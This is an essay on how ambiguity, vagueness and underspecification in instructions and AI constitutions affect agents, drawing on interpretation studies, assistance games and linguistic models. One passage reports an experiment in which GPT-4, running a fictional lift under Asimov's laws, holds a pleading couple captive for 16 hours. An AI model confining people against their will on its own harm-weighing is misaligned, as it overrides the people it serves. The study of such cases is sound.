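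When models stand in for human raters, their verdicts can change at random. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when model judges rated each response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. In DELTA, a random change in one of a rater's two answers turns a definite verdict into 0.5, which looks like real doubt. Researchers can estimate this noise by repeating the questions, including questions about clear cases. Simulated raters that run on the same model may also favor the same interpretation, and repeating the questions won't reveal an interpretation they all miss.

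### Measures that fit each kind

For an ambiguous instruction, a test can measure how many of the plausible readings the agent identifies. An agent that finds one of two readings has 50% coverage. The test should also deduct points for readings that nobody would intend, because otherwise an agent could always get the top score by listing enough readings. Tang and colleagues' score for lists of answers works this way. A separate score should record whether the agent acted on the reading the user meant. If the context didn't make that reading clear and the agent could have asked, a wrong choice is a failure to ask. If it couldn't ask, the test should judge whether it chose sensibly, given how likely each reading was and how much harm a wrong choice would do, and whether it said what it had assumed.

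When an instruction uses a vague term such as "large" orders, the test should check whether the agent gets the clear cases right, treats identical cases alike, and never excludes an order bigger than one it includes. Suppose one agent includes every order from £4,700, four of which are below £5,000. Another includes every order from £5,000 except one for £5,400. Scored against a £5,000 cutoff, the first agent makes four errors and the second makes one. But the first agent gets every clear case right and treats identical orders alike, while the second excludes a £5,400 order and includes smaller ones, which no meaning of "large" can justify.

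Any fixed cutoff from £4,000 to £6,000 would get full marks on these checks, including one that exceeds the budget. If the test is also meant to show whether the agent chose a useful cutoff, the agent's instructions have to include the purpose of the discount.

When an instruction leaves out information the task needs, the test should measure how much of it the agent obtains and how many needless questions it asks. Suppose the agent needs a rate, an end date and the name of someone who can approve the offer. It finds last year's rate in a file and confirms it, asks for the end date, forgets about approval, and asks which font to use. It has obtained two of the three facts and asked one needless question. A question also counts as needless if the agent could have found the answer in the files. The record of the agent's actions shows whether it had evidence for each value before using it, so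 a lucky guess of 10% for the rate gets no credit.

Restrictions need their own score, because an agent can obtain every fact and still do something it isn't permitted to do. The test should give the agent some way to learn of each restriction, such as a warning on a file or a limit in the pricing system, or should use only restrictions that any competent colleague would assume. Otherwise, the test measures whether the agent can guess the designer's rules.

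Scoring this way takes more work, since one instruction may contain several gaps and each needs its own entry. People may also disagree about what kind of gap an instruction contains, as with "Book a reasonable flight". The test designer can settle this by deciding what the simulated traveller knows. If the traveller has a £300 limit, the test can check whether the agent finds it out. If she has no limit, the test can check whether the agent chooses sensibly and tells her what it chose.

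## What changes when the instruction is a standing principle?

The sales manager's instruction concerned a single offer, and the agent could ask her what she meant. A developer who tells a model to "avoid harmful content" is making a rule for every conversation the model will have, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. The model usually can't ask the people who wrote the rule. It can ask the user, but the user didn't write the rule and may be the person it restricts. How a model applies a principle in one case can also shape how it applies that principle later.

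That last effect is especially direct in Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A model answers a request that may be harmful, a copy of the model criticizes the answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites it. Developers train a new model on the rewritten answers. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a randomly chosen principle, and its judgements guide further training. If it counts damage to reputation as "harm" in one judgement and ignores it in another, the new model is trained on both readings.

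In law, too, past applications of a rule guide later ones. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* describes how someone applying a legal rule looks for similar past cases, works out the principle that makes the best sense of them, and applies it to the new case. Lawyers can read the earlier rulings, but a model's judgements during training are stored mainly as changes to its parameters, so nobody can look up how it interpreted "harmful".

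A model that can't ask the drafters what a principle means has to infer the meaning from other sources. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a model fills in the meaning of a general principle like "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour the views most common there. Drafters can help by explaining their reasons. According to *Governing AI through character*, Claude's 2026 constitution is written mainly for Claude and gives reasons for its priorities. A model can use those reasons much as a judge uses the record of a legislative debate.

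### What does "harmful" leave open?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat physical, emotional and reputational harm as distinct meanings of "harmful", but the linguists' tests don't clearly support this. "The fall and the article both harmed him" doesn't sound like a pun, even if the fall broke his leg and the article ruined his reputation. A single definition, "made him worse off", also covers both. These results suggest one general sense. But "harm" may also have a narrower sense within the general one, since "Nobody was harmed in the crash, though it harmed the driver's reputation" sounds fine. The conjunction test misses this kind of narrow sense, as it does with "dog". "Harm" is about as hard to classify as "use" was in the case of the traded gun.

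The classification affects what the model should do. If "harmful" has only the general sense, the rule covers damage to reputation unless something else limits it. If the word also has a narrow, physical sense, the drafters may have meant only physical harm, and the model should check the rest of the document for evidence of which sense they intended.

"Harmful" is also vague, because harm comes in degrees. A review that calls a restaurant's soup cold may drive away a few customers, while a false report of food poisoning could close the restaurant. Some reviews in between would remain borderline cases of harm however much information the model had about them.

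Finally, the rule is underspecified because it leaves out whose harm counts and what can outweigh it. An honest warning about a bad landlord harms him but helps future tenants.

He and colleagues give an example of how much can depend on the missing weights. In 2024 they gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and put it in charge of an imaginary lift. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 about a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. A couple then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 accepted that imprisonment might count as harm, but judged infection worse and kept the doors shut. According to the paper's text, it eventually released them, but in the printed dialogue it is still holding them after 16 hours, even though one is crying and they have tried to prise the doors open.

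GPT-4 needed a way to weigh the two harms against each other. It had already considered both, so a fuller definition of "harm" wouldn't have freed the couple.

### How lawyers divide the work

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this kind of uncertainty in rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that drafters can't remove all doubt about a general word in advance, because they can't foresee every case and don't yet know what they would want in the cases they haven't foreseen. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but its drafters may never have considered a child's electric toy car. Someone then has to decide whether the child's pleasure matters more than a quiet park.

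Open texture covers more than vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an ambulance as a hard case for the park rule. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle. The case is hard because the rule has no exception for emergencies, and the drafters would probably have wanted one.

Some legal scholars, including Lawrence Solum, distinguish interpretation, which is finding out what a text means, from construction, which is deciding what effect to give it. *Living constitutions* (2026) applies Solum's idea of a "construction zone", where the text's meaning doesn't determine the outcome, to constitutions for AI models.

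The distinction fits the three gaps fairly well. If the drafters meant only physical harm, a model that also counts damage to reputation has misinterpreted them, and evidence about their intentions could show this. If they never settled how serious a harm must be, there is no hidden threshold to find. Someone has to construct one, and the relevant questions are what purpose it serves and who has the authority to set it. The same applies to ranking one person's harm against another's, unless the drafters had a ranking in mind and left it out. (He and colleagues use "construction" in the older sense, in which lawyers use it for interpreting statutes generally.)

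Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts can also strike down laws, especially criminal ones, that are too unclear to guide people's behaviour or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against "annoying" assemblies, pointing out that what annoys some people doesn't annoy others. The ordinance didn't specify whose annoyance counted, so it was underspecified as well as vague.

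He et al. suggest a similar check on principles for AI, such as "Choose the response that is most worthwhile". Deleting a principle removes all its gaps, but also any protection it gave. Courts accept many laws with borderline cases for this reason, and developers would have to accept such principles too.

### Why drafters leave terms open

Drafters sometimes want a term to stay open. Lawmakers who disagree can pass a text that each interprets differently (He et al.), and diplomats write open clauses for states with opposing interests for the same reason. Gur-Arieh et al. cite another example, the protest slogan "We are the 99%", which brought together people with different complaints about debt, housing and wages. But the DELTA experiments didn't show that such wording reliably helps.

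Another reason is flexibility. *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* describes how the drafters of the EU's proposed AI Act chose a very broad definition of AI systems so that it could keep up with new technology. A broad definition needn't be vague, because it can still have a precise boundary. Vagueness gives a different kind of flexibility by letting whoever applies the rule decide where the boundary falls in each case. It also makes a rule harder to exploit, whereas people can get around a precise rule, such as a ban on posts with three or more insults, by writing posts with two.

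An unclear rule can make people more careful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who draws on evidence that removing some road markings and signals can reduce speeds and accidents. Drivers who can't rely on markings or signals have to watch one another.

He et al. say that the value of an open rule depends on the institutions that guard against misreadings. In law, legislatures amend statutes, agencies issue detailed regulations, and appeal courts correct judges. He et al. argue that Constitutional AI lacks comparable safeguards, so open wording is riskier there than in law.

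### Measuring disagreement over a principle

To measure how much a principle leaves open, He and colleagues have several interpreters judge whether the same answer complies with it. If *p* is the share who say yes, the disagreement is the entropy of their verdicts:

*D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

*D* is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. With five interpreters, *D* is about 0.72 for one dissenter and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

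The researchers adapted 56 rules from Claude's 2023 constitution and had five open models apply them to answers in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of them. One requires an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

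He and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first, an interpretive constraint, leaves the rule unchanged and gives every model a strategy for reading it. They wrote 12 strategies based on the methods judges use, including a narrow one that keeps close to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. On the five rules the models disagreed about most, average entropy over 5,000 conversations was highest or nearly highest when the models received no strategy.

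No strategy helped with every rule. The researchers also scored each strategy by how much it reduced disagreement where the models had been split, minus how much it added where they had agreed. Most strategies scored above zero for a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only one did for the rule about humanity's benefit. The score weights the two groups of conversations equally, whatever their size, so a strategy can score badly and still lower average disagreement.

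The second remedy, rule refinement, changes the rule's wording. One model acted as 12 interpreters by applying each strategy in turn, while a smaller model rewrote the rule to make their verdicts agree. In one version, the smaller model was trained with reinforcement learning, with 80% of its reward for agreement and 20% for staying close to the original text. Seven people then checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the rule's meaning. The table shows the best revisions that passed this check, with average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

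| Original: the response must… | Revised: the response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
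| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Although the conversations were new, the same model judged the rules during and after the rewriting. Other models might agree less.

Agreement also doesn't show that a revision is good. A version of the method that relied on prompting, with no reward for staying close to the text, turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree that hardly any answer complies with that. The human check caught this version's failures, and He and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what the rulemaker intended. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026),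 the introduction to the PNAS special feature in which the study appeared, lists as an open question how to refine rules without settling for mere consistency.

### Which gaps do these remedies close?

He and colleagues use "interpretive ambiguity" to cover ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. Neither entropy nor DELTA's total can distinguish the three, but the remedies do different things.

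Telling a model to read a rule narrowly or broadly can settle whether "harm" includes damage to reputation, so it addresses ambiguity, or doubt about how far a general term extends. It doesn't settle how serious the harm has to be, because even a narrow reading of "harm" has borderline cases. It also doesn't rank one principle against another. One of the 12 strategies is to read provisions in harmony, but the models applied one rule at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether this helps when rules conflict.

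The first three revisions in the table seem mainly to fix underspecification. A rule to "discourage and oppose" torture gives a model no guidance when nobody mentions torture. A strict interpreter could fail a cake recipe for not opposing torture. The recipe passes under the revised rule because it doesn't promote or condone torture. The changes to the rules on privacy and freedom have the same effect. "Cruelty" is as vague as before, but that hardly matters for a recipe.

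If most WildChat conversations have nothing to do with torture, this one change could explain most of the fall in entropy. This is an inference from the wording, which researchers could check by testing the revised rule only on conversations about cruelty. The explanation works less well for the two rules about humanity, since it is still unclear whether a recipe "prioritizes" reducing global risks.

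The equality rule offers some support for this explanation. Five models disagreed about it in over 85% of conversations, but a single model's judgments barely varied across the 12 strategies, with a maximum average entropy of 0.029. Each model may have its own way of judging whether an answer that never mentions equality complies, which stays the same under every reading strategy.

### One constitution, several ways to apply it

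A list of principles leaves open how to combine them, even if each one is clear. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how much this matters by reversing Constitutional AI. They started with people's choices between two answers, had a model propose principles to explain those choices, and used the principles to predict choices on new pairs. They use the term "executor" for whatever turns the principles into a choice.

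Suppose answer A is shorter and friendlier, answer B is more accurate, and the list has one principle for each of these qualities. An executor that takes a majority vote of the principles would choose A by two to one. An executor that follows the applicable principle that best predicted past choices would choose B if that principle is accuracy. Both choices are consistent with the list.

Across three datasets and six models, a language model that read the whole list and chose for itself agreed with a majority vote on 73.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The language model matched people's choices slightly more often than the vote did, at 64.5% against 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues warn that some of this accuracy comes from the model's own preferences, which it can use to fill gaps in the list.

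The 73.4% figure may reflect differences in how the language model understands the principles as well as how it combines them. Comparing the majority vote with the executor that follows the best single principle isolates the effect of combining them, because both start from the same verdicts on each principle. These two agreed on 83.4% of pairs, so the method of combining the verdicts changed about one choice in six.

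Differences in understanding were measured separately. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task. Much of the disagreement between models was therefore ordinary inconsistency.

Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones and rewriting others with examples of where they had failed. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Agreement between models on what a principle favoured hardly changed. Machines wrote all these principles, and a list that people had written and ranked might leave less open to interpretation.

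A ranking wouldn't settle every conflict, though. Asimov's laws have an explicit order of priority, but imprisonment and infection both fell under the first law, so GPT-4 couldn't use the order to choose between them.

### What is lost when a model settles the meaning?

He et al. want interpreters to agree more often, whereas Gur-Arieh et al. argue that disagreement is often worth keeping. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model picking one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate people would otherwise have had about it.

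People and institutions often settle what open terms mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three ways. A model applies its choice on a huge scale. Users are more likely to treat its answer as final than as one opinion among several. And unlike a model, a court or medical body that settles a term usually gives reasons under its own name and allows others to challenge them.

In one case, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that a new law had banned for depicting "sex acts". Some passages make the Bible a borderline case, but a yes or no from ChatGPT hides this from the librarian. Another case is an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT, which said yes without qualification, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. ChatGPT's answer made a contestable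 choice look like a fact about English, whereas a judge would normally compare the competing definitions and publish reasons that other people could criticize.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that He and colleagues are wrong to treat disagreement as noise. Models disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of conversations, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues take as a sign that the rule delegates a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. They say the problem could be worse if the models all agreed, because the choice would then look settled.

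This is a strong point about terms like "harmful", but the 85% figure is weak evidence for it. The rule asks whether an answer indicates "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and an answer about a spreadsheet formula indicates no such desire. The models may have disagreed about whether that counts as a violation, not about what is good for humanity. Such a disagreement has little moral value, and the drafters could remove it by stating when the rule applies.

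### Does the argument apply equally to ambiguity and vagueness?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues deliberately treat ambiguity and vagueness together because most of the harms they describe can follow from either. This makes sense for harms that concern who decides. A model makes a value judgement that the public may never get to debate, whether it picks the physical sense of "harmful" or sets how serious a harm must be to count.

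Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish two other harms. A loss of alternatives, which mostly concerns ambiguity, occurs when the user never sees the rival interpretations. A loss of residuals, which mostly concerns vagueness, occurs when the model forces a doubtful or misfitting case into a category.

The worry about broken coalitions is also more serious for ambiguity than for vagueness. Suppose half of a committee supports a ban on "harmful" posts because they think it covers only threats to safety, and the other half because they think it also protects reputations. Choosing either sense gives half the committee a rule it never agreed to. If the members disagree only about how serious the harm must be, a threshold in the middle gives each side part of what it wanted.

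The remedies for ambiguity and vagueness differ even more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that defining a term can remove its ambiguity but leave it vague. They suggest showing users several interpretations side by side, which works for a few distinct senses but not for a continuous range of thresholds. For a borderline case, they recommend a short explanation of why it could be decided either way. They also suggest comparing a new case with examples that the policy allows or prohibits. This helps with vagueness because each decided example narrows the range of doubt, but it resolves an ambiguity only if the examples include a case that fits one sense and not another.

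A proposal reposted by The Living Library would extend the use of examples by giving each AI company an internal court, whose rulings would build up into a kind of common law. The court could gradually work out how serious a harm must be to count. If the drafters meant physical harm but forgot to write "physical", amending the rule would be quicker.

A model can detect either kind of gap by applying several paraphrases of a policy to the same case. If the verdicts differ, it sends the case to the people who wrote the policy, who still have to work out whether to choose one meaning, set a threshold or add something they left out.

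### Must a system settle on one meaning?

To be useful, a model must often choose one interpretation of a principle. A moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down, and listing five theories of harm doesn't settle that decision. A parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a six-year-old may want an answer before the film starts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept the need to choose, and object only when the choice leads to one of the harms they describe.

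A system can decide one case without settling what a word means in every future case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges who rule only on the dispute in front of them and leave the larger question open. A moderation system could likewise remove a post that falsely accuses a named doctor of killing patients without deciding whether all damage to reputation is "harmful".

Similar posts should get the same treatment, so even a narrow decision sets a precedent. Developers can limit the danger by recording each decision with its reasons, letting the people it affects challenge it, and allowing the drafters to overrule it. The record should also show what kind of gap the system had to fill. If the system chose between possible meanings, the drafters can check its choice against what they meant. If it set a threshold, they can ask whether the threshold serves the rule's purpose. If it had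 to decide whether a tenant's honest warning outweighs the harm to the landlord's reputation, they may find that they never decided which matters more and now need to do so.

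## Could uncertainty about intent replace the distinction?

Every gap described so far leaves a system unsure what the user wants, so perhaps a single calculation could deal with them all. The system would assign a probability to each thing the user might want and choose the action with the best expected result, including asking a question. The reading of "with large orders", the cutoff for "large" and the discount rate would be three unknowns in the same calculation, and the system would never need to know which kind of gap it faced.

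### One calculation for every gap

Let θ (theta) be a full description of what the sales manager wants, such as "10% off for every account with an order of £5,000 or more". Let U(a, θ) be the value of action *a* if θ is what she wants, and let *r* be a possible reply to a question. Then:

*Value of acting = the most that any action a can achieve on Σ P(θ) × U(a, θ)*

*Value of asking = Σ P(r) × (the most that any action a can achieve on Σ P(θ | r) × U(a, θ)) − cost of asking*

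Σ means a sum over every θ or every reply. The system asks a clarifying question if the second value is higher. This follows the rule for competing readings, but with more unknowns.

Treating the unknowns together helps because evidence about one can settle another. Suppose the 40 accounts with large orders have spent £250,000, the other 170 customers have spent another £250,000, and the manager says the offer will cost £25,000. The rate is then 10% on the narrow reading and 5% on the wide one. If the agent asks for the rate and she says 10%, her answer also shows that she meant the narrow reading. An agent that handled the two unknowns separately would probably ask two questions.

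This view has a mathematical form called an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates these probabilities after every human action. REVOIR, the system that weighs questions by how much they would improve the result, is built on the same idea. Its designers, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, tested it on missing preferences as well as ambiguous questions. In a simulated kitchen, an agent had to carry out instructions like "prepare an omelet for breakfast" for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

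Linguists have made a similar merger in the rational speech act model, which turns Grice's account of conversation into probabilities. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker refers to one of them with a single word, and the listener hears "blue". Taken literally, the word fits both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so in the model she says "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that fits it alone and says "blue" half the time. If the listener had no reason to expect one blue object over the other, the probability that the speaker meant the square is ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓), or 60%.

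When the words themselves leave something open, researchers add a variable, *x*, and the listener works out *x* and the state of the world, *s*, together from the utterance, *u*:

*P(s, x | u) is proportional to P(u | s, x) × P(s) × P(x)*

For "heavy", *x* is the weight above which something counts as heavy. For "the boxes are heavy", *x* determines whether each box is heavy or only the whole load. For "every horse didn't jump over the fence", it determines whether none of the horses jumped or just not all of them. *Fixing free parameters*, a chapter on these models, treats the threshold for a vague adjective the same way as the variable that resolves an ambiguity. So one equation covers both vagueness and ambiguity, and assistance games extend the approach to things the user never mentioned.

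### Does the user always have something in mind?

In an assistance game, the human has a definite intent. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws her goal from a fixed distribution before play begins. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets her preference change between rounds, but she has one in every round. The simulated users in REVOIR's tests also had a definite intent, because the researchers wrote it into their prompts.

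A real manager may have no cutoff for "large", and this changes how much it is worth to ask her for one. Suppose the agent thinks that any cutoff from £4,000 to £6,000 is equally likely to be hers, and that each account on the wrong side of it costs £20. If the agent uses £5,000, it can expect to get about 5.75 of the 22 borderline accounts wrong, assuming that orders are spread evenly within each band of the ledger. The expected loss is £115, so a £10 question seems well worth asking. But if she has no cutoff and would be equally happy with any figure in the range, the agent can't get an account wrong, and the question is worth nothing. The value of asking therefore depends on whether the spread of cutoffs, which is the same in both cases, represents one hidden fact or many acceptable choices.

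A defender of the single calculation can reply that θ should describe the manager's purposes instead of her cutoff. The agent would then assess how well each cutoff served her budget and her customers, without assuming that she had a figure in mind. This is a good change, and it fits REVOIR, which scores how good a result is and doesn't require the agent to identify the intent exactly. But to make it, the designer has to recognize that "large" is vague and that the rate isn't.

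Research on vague adjectives supports the same conclusion. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) notes that, on standard theories, speaker and hearer are both typically uncertain about the threshold for a word like "tall". If the speaker doesn't know the threshold, the hearer can't find it by working out what she had in mind. Qing and Franke (2014) instead derive whether an adjective applies from what would make it most useful in context.

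*Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* compared Bayesian models of vague adjectives with people's judgements. The models predicted what people took a description to communicate better than whether people thought it was true, mainly because they predicted the thresholds for applying the adjectives badly. An agent sorting orders into "large" and "not large" has to judge something like whether a description is true, which the models predicted less well. The paper suggests that adding conventions about thresholds from semantic theory might help, which would mean giving vague words special treatment.

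Unformed preferences cause a different problem. If the manager has never thought about how long the offer should run, the options the agent shows her may influence what she comes to want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a question can't make the expected result worse. But their argument assumes that a question changes only what the agent knows, not the value of each action. A question that creates a preference breaks that assumption. Asking only "one week or two?" could lead her to choose two weeks when she would have preferred two months if she had thought of it.

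### Where do the possibilities come from?

The formula can weigh only the possibilities someone puts into it. The two readings of the discount instruction come from its grammar, the possible cutoffs come from the scale of order sizes, and the email tool may have a field for the rate. But there is no similar source for a list of the restrictions that the manager thought too obvious to mention.

Even linguists who use the rational speech act model usually write the list of possible meanings themselves. Scontras and colleagues note that the models of the sentences about boxes and horses don't explain where each sentence's two readings come from. A model of "He is tall", said of a basketball player, includes only two comparison classes, basketball players and people in general. They also say that the field has no settled method for choosing which alternative utterances to include, although the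 calculation depends on that choice.

Even a long list of possible goals can omit what the user wants. The environment in *AssistanceZero* allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but its designers defined the space in advance. The size of that space would not help a user who wanted something outside it.

REVOIR uses a language model to propose possible intents, but the model proposes only a few at a time, five for factual questions. Suppose none of them includes hiding the customers' email addresses from one another, and that exposing the addresses would cost the company £50,000 in lost business. The expected loss from exposing them is then calculated as zero, so asking about it can never seem worthwhile. If the agent had given the restriction even a 1% chance, the expected loss would have been £500. REVOIR can propose new intents after each message, but the manager is unlikely to mention the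 addresses until they have been exposed.

The agents in AM-Bench asked about missing constraints in fewer than one run in twenty, perhaps because they never considered that a constraint might be missing. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped an agent with this problem. It would need a separate check for unstated constraints.

A system also needs to assign the right probability to each possible intent. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested models on a game in which a listener hears a clue, such as "early winter", and guesses a number from 0 to 100 on a scale from hot to cold. The average guesses of the best model in each family correlated with people's at above 0.9, but people's guesses varied more than any model's. Adding the rational speech act calculation didn't significantly improve the models' accuracy as listeners, but it did improve their clues as speakers.

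To decide when to ask, an agent needs to estimate how much people's meanings vary, as well as the average. An agent might correctly estimate that people's average cutoff for "large" is about £5,000, but wrongly conclude that everyone's cutoff is between £4,900 and £5,100. It would then see almost no reason to check with a manager who has a firm cutoff of £4,200. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may estimate this variation better.

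### What evidence would settle each unknown?

In principle the calculation can use any kind of evidence, including what the manager left out. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants last year's rate of 10% and a 30% chance that she wants a new rate of 5%. If she omits the rate 80% of the time when she wants the usual one and 20% of the time when she wants a new one, her silence raises the probability that she wants 10% to about 90%. If she omits it equally often in both cases, her silence leaves that probability at 70%. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out, what an assistant should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole pattern of behaviour, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

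The agent still has to know where to look. Last year's files may show which reading the manager meant and what rate she wants. But if "large" is vague as she uses it, she has no exact cutoff for the files to reveal, though they may contain clues to the purpose of the offer. An agent that assumed there was one could search every past email and find only what other people had called large.

The formula works least well for permission. Suppose the agent could save £500 by using a colleague's password, is 99% sure that the manager would agree, and estimates the harm at £10,000 if she wouldn't. The expected loss is £100, so under the formula the agent should go ahead. Raising the estimated harm to £100,000 would reverse the answer, but a saving of £2,000 would then reverse it again. As with defaults, a good guess that she would agree isn't permission, so the designer should remove unauthorized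 actions from the options before the calculation starts, and keep asking for access as an option.

### Do the boundaries hold up in philosophy?

Some philosophers would say that the three kinds were never properly separate. Supervaluationists judge a vague sentence by all the acceptable ways of making it precise, so the sentence seems to have many meanings. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, go further. They defend a view, which Frege accepted, that we can't properly call a sentence true until its vagueness is removed. On their account, "The £5,500 order is large" expresses many precise propositions, one for each acceptable cutoff, and so isn't strictly true. Speakers can still use such sentences because a sentence is close enough to true for ordinary purposes if all the propositions it expresses are true. If a vague sentence expresses many propositions and an ambiguous one expresses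 two, vagueness might just be ambiguity with more meanings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two meanings of "bat" are definitely meanings of the word, whereas sharpenings are only acceptable ways of making a term more precise. It says these theories, if anything, make vagueness resemble polysemy. The difference affects what counts as a misunderstanding. Someone who brings a baseball bat to a talk on flying mammals has misunderstood the invitation, but someone who starts "large" at £4,900 when a colleague starts it at £5,100 hasn't misunderstood anything.

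Ambiguity and vagueness also remain distinct if we accept everything Braun and Sider say. With two readings and cutoffs in whole pounds from £4,000 to £6,000, the manager's sentence expresses 4,002 propositions. On the narrow reading, the offer goes to between 28 and 50 accounts, depending on the cutoff. On the wide reading, it always goes to at least 200. An agent that considered all 4,002 propositions would still find two separate groups, with a continuous range inside each.

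A second challenge comes from contextualism about language in general, a broader claim than the contextualist theory of vagueness. The philosopher François Recanati, in *Literal Meaning* (2004), and the linguist Robyn Carston, in *Thoughts and Utterances* (2002), argue that the words of almost any sentence don't fully determine what the speaker uses it to say. In John Searle's example, someone ordered to cut the grass stabs the lawn with a knife. They haven't obeyed, although the meaning of "cut" doesn't specify a mower. If every instruction needs filling in like this, underspecification seems to be a feature of all language rather than a distinct kind of gap.

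An omission makes an instruction underspecified only if the hearer can't fill in the information needed to carry it out. A gardener told to "cut the grass" can fill in what's missing, but a robot that knows nothing about lawns can't.

Contextualism mainly challenges the notion of ambiguity in single words. Carston argues that speakers routinely adjust a word's meaning to the occasion. If so, no dictionary could list every sense in advance, which would help explain why "use" and "harm" are so hard to classify. The argument doesn't affect the attachment of "with large orders", where the grammar produces the readings.

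Hard cases like these blur the boundaries, but the Stanford entry says that difficulty in telling ambiguity from generality in some cases is no reason to give up the distinction. Likewise, "large" in the manager's instruction has no exact boundary, yet it clearly separates the 28 biggest accounts from the 190 smallest. Teller (2016), in *Modeling Truth*, similarly agrees with Braun and Sider that almost nothing we say is literally true in the sense that requires precise propositions, but keeps that notion of truth as a useful idealization.

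### One rule with different inputs

The single calculation works well as a common rule for choosing between permitted actions, and it lets the agent compare a question about the reading with one about the rate. But it can't replace the distinction, because the designer must know what kind of gap there is to decide which possibilities to list, what counts as a mistake, and where to look for evidence.

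The calculation can also help when the kind itself is uncertain. A traveller who says "Book a reasonable flight" may or may not have a price limit in mind. Suppose a £320 flight has a 50% chance of exceeding her limit if she has one, and a booking over the limit would cost £100 to put right. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she has a limit, booking without asking has an expected loss of £30, so it should ask about her limit if asking costs £10. If it puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is £5, and it should book without asking. The agent needs to consider both the possibility that "reasonable" is vague and the possibility that it leaves out a budget, but it doesn't have to decide between them.

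REVOIR's results partly support dividing up the inputs. In the kitchen tests, it did substantially better when it split the user's intent into components and updated each separately, though it also did well with a single undivided estimate when it had examples of other users. But an agent that kept the reading and the rate completely separate would lose the link between them that the £25,000 budget provided.

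REVOIR also calculates only one question ahead, which its designers call short-sighted. This could matter when an action needs several missing details. If the manager's agent needs both a rate and an end date to send an offer, neither answer is enough by itself, so a calculation that stops after one reply could assign no value to either question. The agent should consider asking for both details together.

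Developers can't assume that more reasoning will lead a model to make such a calculation unprompted. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked very few clarifying questions at reasoning effort settings above "low". The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question.
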